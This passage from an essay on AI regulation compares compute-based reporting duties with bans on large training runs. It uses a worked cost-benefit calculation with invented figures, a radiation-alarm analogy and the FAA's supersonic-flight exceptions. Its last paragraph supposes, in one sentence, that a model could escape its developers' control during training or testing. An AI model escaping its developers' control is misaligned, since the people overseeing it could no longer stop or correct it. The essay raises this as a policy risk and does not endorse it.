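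The two sides therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nearly everyone on both sides would accept compute as one factor in deciding which developers should report to the government, but they disagree about how much else should depend on it.

### Two kinds of mistake

American nuclear regulations guard against both false alarms and late ones when they limit how radiation alarms are set. According to eCFR, some older licensees may set their alarms no lower than 5 millirems per hour, to avoid false alarms, and no higher than 20. Workers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too easily, but if the setting is too high, the warning comes too late.

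A legislature can compare the two errors with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a model would cause a disaster, M the harm it would do, q the chance that a legal duty prevents it, and B the cost of imposing the duty on that model. The duty is worth its cost if

p × q × M > B,

so the break-even probability is B / (qM). The following figures are invented, with a disaster that costs $100 billion:

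| | Reporting and testing | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to impose on one model | $1 million | $10 billion in lost benefits |
| Chance of preventing a disaster | 10% | 100% |
| Break-even probability of disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

A legislature could reasonably require tests of a model that is almost certainly harmless. To justify banning it, the legislature would have to believe disaster was a thousand times as likely, even under the table's generous assumption that a ban always works.

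Even if the danger rises smoothly with compute, with no jump in what models can do, this calculation gives a cutoff, which belongs where the expected harm prevented equals the cost of the duty. That point depends partly on prices and values, so it moves when people change their minds about what a model is worth or how bad a disaster would be. It also moves as training methods improve.

The calculation also gives Holmes's remark a precise meaning. Just above the right line, a model is barely worth regulating, and just below it, barely worth exempting, so a small error in placing the line costs little. Suppose the law exempts a model whose probability of disaster is 10% above break-even, meaning 1.1 times as high. The expected loss is a tenth of B:

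$100,000 if the law has failed to require tests, and $1 billion if it has failed to impose a ban.

If the probability is ten times the break-even value, the losses rise to $9 million for a testing duty and $90 billion for a ban. The same error in estimating the danger therefore costs 10,000 times as much for a ban. A ban needs much better evidence about where the danger lies, even though the curve is equally smooth in both cases.

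Supporters of a ban can accept this reasoning but dispute the inputs. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction. If the harm is a million times larger than in the table, the break-even probability for a ban falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and a low cap looks reasonable despite great uncertainty. Opponents can reply that the probability at 10^24 FLOP may be even lower, since developers have trained many models above that level without a catastrophe. They can also question the assumption that a ban is 100% effective, since one that covers only some countries, or that better methods soon undermine, may delay a disaster without preventing it.

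Banning a harmless model is also a harder mistake to correct than setting a reporting threshold that misses a dangerous one. The dangerous model may still come to light through incidents or outside testing, though perhaps too late. Nobody builds the banned model, so that mistake stays hidden.

The supersonic ban partly solved this problem by letting the FAA authorise test flights in isolated areas. A ban on large training runs could make similar exceptions for supervised experiments. That would work if the main danger is people misusing a finished model. But if a model could escape its developers' control during training or testing, the experiment would carry the same risk as the training runs the ban forbids.
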